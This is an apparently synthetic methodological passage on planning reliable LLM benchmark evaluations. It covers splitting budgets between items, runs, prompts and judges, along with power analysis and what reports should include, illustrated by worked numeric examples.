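Suppose six models take 50 pass/fail items three times each. The run noise $E$, which is the variance across runs averaged over models and items, is 0.10. The tester averages the three runs and removes each model's and each item's average, which leaves a variance of 0.0733. Averaging three runs reduces the run noise to a third of $E$ (0.0333), so the model-by-item part $I$ is 0.04. The models' overall averages have a variance of 0.0115, and subtracting $0.0733/50$ gives $M = 0.01$ for differences in ability. These are the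 components used in the earlier worked example.

The estimate of $M$ is by far the least certain, because it comes from only six models. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.07, so it is safer to plan for a target error in points, which doesn't depend on $M$, than for a target reliability.

Two or three runs are enough for a pilot. Zhou and colleagues took half of their 99 programming problems, computed an intraclass correlation (ICC) across problems from two or three runs, and compared it with the value from the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs. Most of the error came from the choice of problems, and more runs wouldn't reduce that part.

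### New items, the same items or one item

The best design depends on what the tester wants to claim. The table shows designs that would reach a reliability of 0.90, given the variance components estimated from the pilot.

| Claim about the order of the models | Items | Runs | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would hold on new items | 126 | 1 | 126 |
| It would hold on new items | 54 | 5 | 270 |
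| It would hold on the same ten items | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| It would hold on one particular item | 1 | 18 | 18 |

For new items, the error variance of a model's score is $I/n + E/(nK)$, where $n$ is the number of items and $K$ is the number of runs. If every answer costs the same and new items are free, the budget fixes the total number of answers, $nK$, and therefore the second term. Only adding items reduces the first term, so it is best to use as many items as possible and run each one once.

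Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument for one agent's accuracy. They calculate that, with 400 answers in total, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 questions once each would lower it by another 47%. They assume that the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs of the same question. That ratio is higher than any they observed, but the advantage of more questions is nearly as large at the observed ratios.

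For a claim about a fixed set of items, the run noise is $E/(nK)$. Adding items or repeats reduces it, but once the benchmark is chosen, a tester can only add repeats. The run noise is about 1.4 points for either sixteen runs of 30 items or one run of 500.

Some items need more repeats than others. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) suggests sampling every question a few times, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. The paper addresses variation across altered versions of a question, but the same arithmetic applies to repeats.

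Giving more runs to items with a higher estimated standard deviation can backfire after a short pilot. Take the invented test in which 10 of the 100 items are unsteady and the model gets each of those right half the time. With 500 answers divided equally among the items, the error is 0.71 points. If the tester knew which ten items were unsteady and used all 500 answers on them, the error would be 0.22 points. But in a two-run pilot, each unsteady item has a 50% chance of giving the same result twice. An item that does so has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no more runs and its score stays at 0 or 1. The overall error then rises to about 1.1 points, which is worse than with equal division. Every item should therefore get a minimum share of the later runs.

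More careful allocation can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a method for dividing 1,100 answers between tasks and repeats on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The method's confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice as many answers to match that.

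Repeating a single item reduces the error in its score, but adding other items does not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a method that needs no repeats if the model answers with a single token and the tester can see the token probabilities. The tester uses the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the run noise from sampling. This doesn't work if the model reasons in text before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which can vary between runs.

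### When new items cost money

Someone has to write and check each new item, so repeats can be the cheaper way to reduce the error. Let $c_0$ be the cost of a new item and $c_1$ the cost of running it once on every model in the study. A budget $B$ buys $n = B/(c_0 + Kc_1)$ items, and the error variance for new items becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I + \frac{E}{K}\right) = \frac{(c_0 + Kc_1)(I + E/K)}{B}$$

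Multiplying out the top gives $Ic_0 + Ec_1 + Ic_1K + Ec_0/K$. The first two terms don't depend on $K$. The third rises with $K$ and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{E\,c_0}{I\,c_1}}$$

If a run costs 1 and an item costs 10, with $E = 0.10$ and $I = 0.04$, then $K = \sqrt{2.5 \times 10} = 5$. The table shows what a budget of 1,500 buys at these costs.

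| Runs per item | Items | Error of one model's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 125 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 75 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.0 |

Two to ten runs are nearly as good as five, so rough estimates of the variance components and costs are enough. The number of models matters more. If an item costs as much as 20 answers, the cost ratio with two models is 10, and the formula gives five runs. With 20 models, the ratio falls to 1 and the formula gives 1.6 runs.

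Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for a single model's accuracy, with $D + I$ in place of $I$ because item difficulty also counts as error. This lowers the best number of runs in the example from five to about three. On their own programming problems, run noise was 0.28 times the variance between problems, so five runs would be optimal only if a new problem cost as much as 88 answers. They calculate that repeating becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs as much as 3.5 answers, but runs come in whole numbers, and two beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven answers.

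Miller suggests adding runs until $E/K$, the average variance between runs of the same item divided by the number of runs per item, is much smaller than the variance between items. This rule doesn't account for the cost of the runs. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, two runs per item cut the variance of its score by a third compared with one run, four by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead of adding runs. In the same example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of 0 would triple the variance between items.

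With $K$ chosen, the number of items follows from the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends this calculation, called power analysis. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two models at the 5% level, the standard formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2(I + E/K)}{\delta^2}$$

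Reliably detecting a difference of three points therefore requires about 2,400 items with one run each, or 1,050 with five. The 1,500-unit study above, with 100 items and five runs, could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

The formula assumes independent items. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, was three times as large when he accounted for this grouping. For such a test, the number of passages matters more than the number of questions.

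### Planning a test scored by judges

A judge adds a kind of error that more items can't reduce. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand had nine judges score the 42 systems' answers on three public benchmarks, three times each, from 0 to 5. The error is whatever could change the order of the systems:

$$\text{error variance} = \frac{I}{n} + \frac{J}{g} + \frac{L}{ng} + \frac{E}{ngK}$$

$g$ is the number of judges and $E$ is the judges' run noise. $J$ measures how far particular judges favor particular systems across all questions, and $L$ measures how far they favor particular systems' answers to particular questions. Only $J/g$ does not depend on $n$, so with one judge and unlimited questions, the other error terms vanish and reliability approaches $M/(M + J)$, the limit of 0.60 for MT-Bench mentioned earlier.

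The minimum detectable difference, $1.96\sqrt{2 \times \text{error variance}}$, has a floor for the same reason. For MT-Bench with one judge and one run, it is 0.63 points at 30 questions and 0.54 at 80. With unlimited questions, it would be about 0.47, based on Anand's variance components. Despite the name, a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only half the time. For an 80% chance, it has to be 1.4 times as large.

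Anand calculates that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions and three repeats, and advises adding judges before adding items. So many judges are needed mainly because, with only 30 questions, $I/n$ alone accounts for nearly all the error that a reliability of 0.80 allows. By the same components, 60 questions with six judges and one run also reach about 0.80, with 360 judgments per system instead of 2,250. Anand finds the same design when searching for the best use of 360 judgments. One run was best for every total number of judgments in that search, and the three repeats served to measure the noise.

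The limit also depends on which judges the tester would accept as substitutes for one another. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the other six, the limit rose to 0.80 for MT-Bench and to 0.83 and 0.92 for the other two benchmarks. If the claim is only about one named judge's preferences, $J$ is not error.

Changing how the judges score can help more than adding judges. MT-Bench's own instructions, with a 10-point scale and some reference answers, raised the benchmark's limit from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the limit was 0.986, though only 11 systems remained in that analysis. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a tester using this method has to run each pair in both orders.

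Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, and all 17 were smaller than the minimum detectable difference. Some may still be real, because the threshold is for two systems from a varied set, while many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. Wang found very little model-by-item variance between such closely related models, and judges may also disagree less about them. Publishing the papers' own item results would settle which improvements are real.

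Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) accepted a conclusion about two systems only when judges from two providers agreed. On 23 pairs of systems, the average share of conclusions that matched human preferences rose from 80% to 90%. But Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so requiring them to agree added nothing. Pairing either with a weaker judge could remove most of the weaker judge's errors, but the two judges then agreed on a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

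### A design with prompts, models and runs

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* also uses its simulated ratings, from three models with four prompts each, for a decision study that includes prompt wording as another source of error. The objects of measurement are 120 language learners' responses, which have a variance of 1.089. The error variance of one rating is 0.386, of which 0.052 comes from prompts that rank the responses differently, 0.154 from models that rank them differently, 0.072 from particular combinations of prompt and model, and 0.108 from run noise. The reliability of one rating is therefore $1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74$.

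| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per response | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a fixed pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Using five runs reduces only the 0.108 part of the error, while adding a second prompt and a second model reduces every part. The values in the last column are lower because differences in strictness between models and between prompts also count as error there. If the tester will always use these three models and makes no claim about others, stable disagreements between the models no longer count as error, and the ranking reliability of the 4 × 3 × 1 design rises from 0.93 to 0.98.

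These variances were chosen for the tutorial, so the table illustrates the method and isn't evidence that repeats are rarely worthwhile. The example does show two limits of any decision study. With three models, the 95% interval for the variance in their strictness runs from 0.02 to 4.1, so a pilot this small can hardly estimate it. The simulated judges also reward length, giving 0.23 points more than human raters for each standard deviation of extra words. All three models share this bias, so it counts as reliable variance, and adding ratings doesn't remove it.

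### What the published rules of thumb are for

Published advice on the number of runs varies from two to 32, partly because each recommendation serves a different purpose.

| Runs | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues | Fewer swaps in a ranking on the same items |
| 2–3 | Zhou and colleagues | Estimating run noise in a pilot |
| 8–16, or 32 for hard tasks | Mustahsan and colleagues | A settled ICC over questions for one agent |
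| 11, or at least 15 for noisy questions | Yagubyan | Matching the majority of 50 verdicts on one question |

We can't tell from any of these numbers how many runs a claim about new items needs, because that depends on the costs and on the ratio of $E$ to $I$. The evidence for two runs and for 8 to 32 runs also has the flaws described earlier, and Yagubyan's 15 runs are too few for closely split questions. Only the advice to run a pilot applies easily to other tests, because every test needs a second run to measure its run noise.

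### A template for the report

Many papers leave out information that readers need to assess reliability. Anand found that, of 227 papers that compared systems using a judge, about 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated and 46% reported any uncertainty.

Every report should give the model versions, dates, prompts, temperature, numbers of items and runs, scoring method, and counts of errors and unusable answers. If it includes a reliability coefficient, it should also state the objects of measurement, the formula, and whether the coefficient applies to one run or an average of runs. The other details to report depend on whether the score is for a whole benchmark, a single item, or something in between.

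| Level | For claims about the same items | For claims about new items, add |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Score and its run noise; paired differences between models with 95% intervals; how often each model keeps its rank | Standard error that includes the choice of items; number of independent groups of items |
| Subscale | Number of items; score and its run noise; repeatability of any profile | Intervals suited to small samples; reliabilities from separate halves of the items; whether the subscale predicts its own true score better than the total does |
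| Item | Passes out of runs; plausible range for the success probability; saved answers | Results on other items about the same topic |

Rank stability is worth reporting because some positions in a ranking can be more stable than others. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) resampled the prompts behind a table of eight models. The least reproducible model kept its place in 99% of the resamples, but the top two kept theirs in only 68%. Switching between two equally defensible ways of merging repeated sessions also changed the study's headline figure by seven points, so testers should choose the merging method before they see the results.

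Subscales have too few items for the usual error bars, which are based on the normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these intervals are usually far too narrow on small sets of items, and recommends Bayesian intervals or other methods designed for small samples.

### The template applied to a flawed report

The following report is invented, but each of its mistakes is common.

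> We ran models A and B three times on 200 questions, 20 in each of ten subjects. A scored 74% and B scored 72%. The benchmark is highly reliable (ICC = 0.94), so A is the better model. A's biggest lead is in law (85% to 75%), while B's is in chemistry (80% to 70%). A refused question 112, about medication doses, on all three runs, so it will not give dosing advice.

The ICC can't support the claim that A is better. With only two models, it was probably computed over questions, in which case it doesn't measure how well the test separates A from B. If it applies to the average of three runs, the ICC for one run is 0.84.

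The report gives no errors for the scores. With the pilot's components, they would be as follows.

| Comparison | Observed, in points | Standard error, same items | Standard error, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's overall lead | 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| A's lead in law | 10 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| A's lead in law minus its lead in chemistry | 20 | 8.2 | 12.1 |

A's overall lead is about one standard error even on the same 200 questions, so the data don't show which model is better. The lead in law isn't significant either.

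The contrast between law and chemistry is larger, at 2.4 standard errors on the same items, but these subjects were chosen after the results were known because they were the most extreme of ten. If A and B were equally good at every question, run noise alone would produce a contrast of about 18 points between the most extreme subjects. Claiming a difference in subject strengths would require naming the two subjects in advance and testing A and B on new questions in each.

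Three refusals in three runs of question 112 are compatible with a refusal rate as low as 37%. Twenty more runs would show how often A refuses that question, but a claim about dosing advice in general requires other questions about doses.
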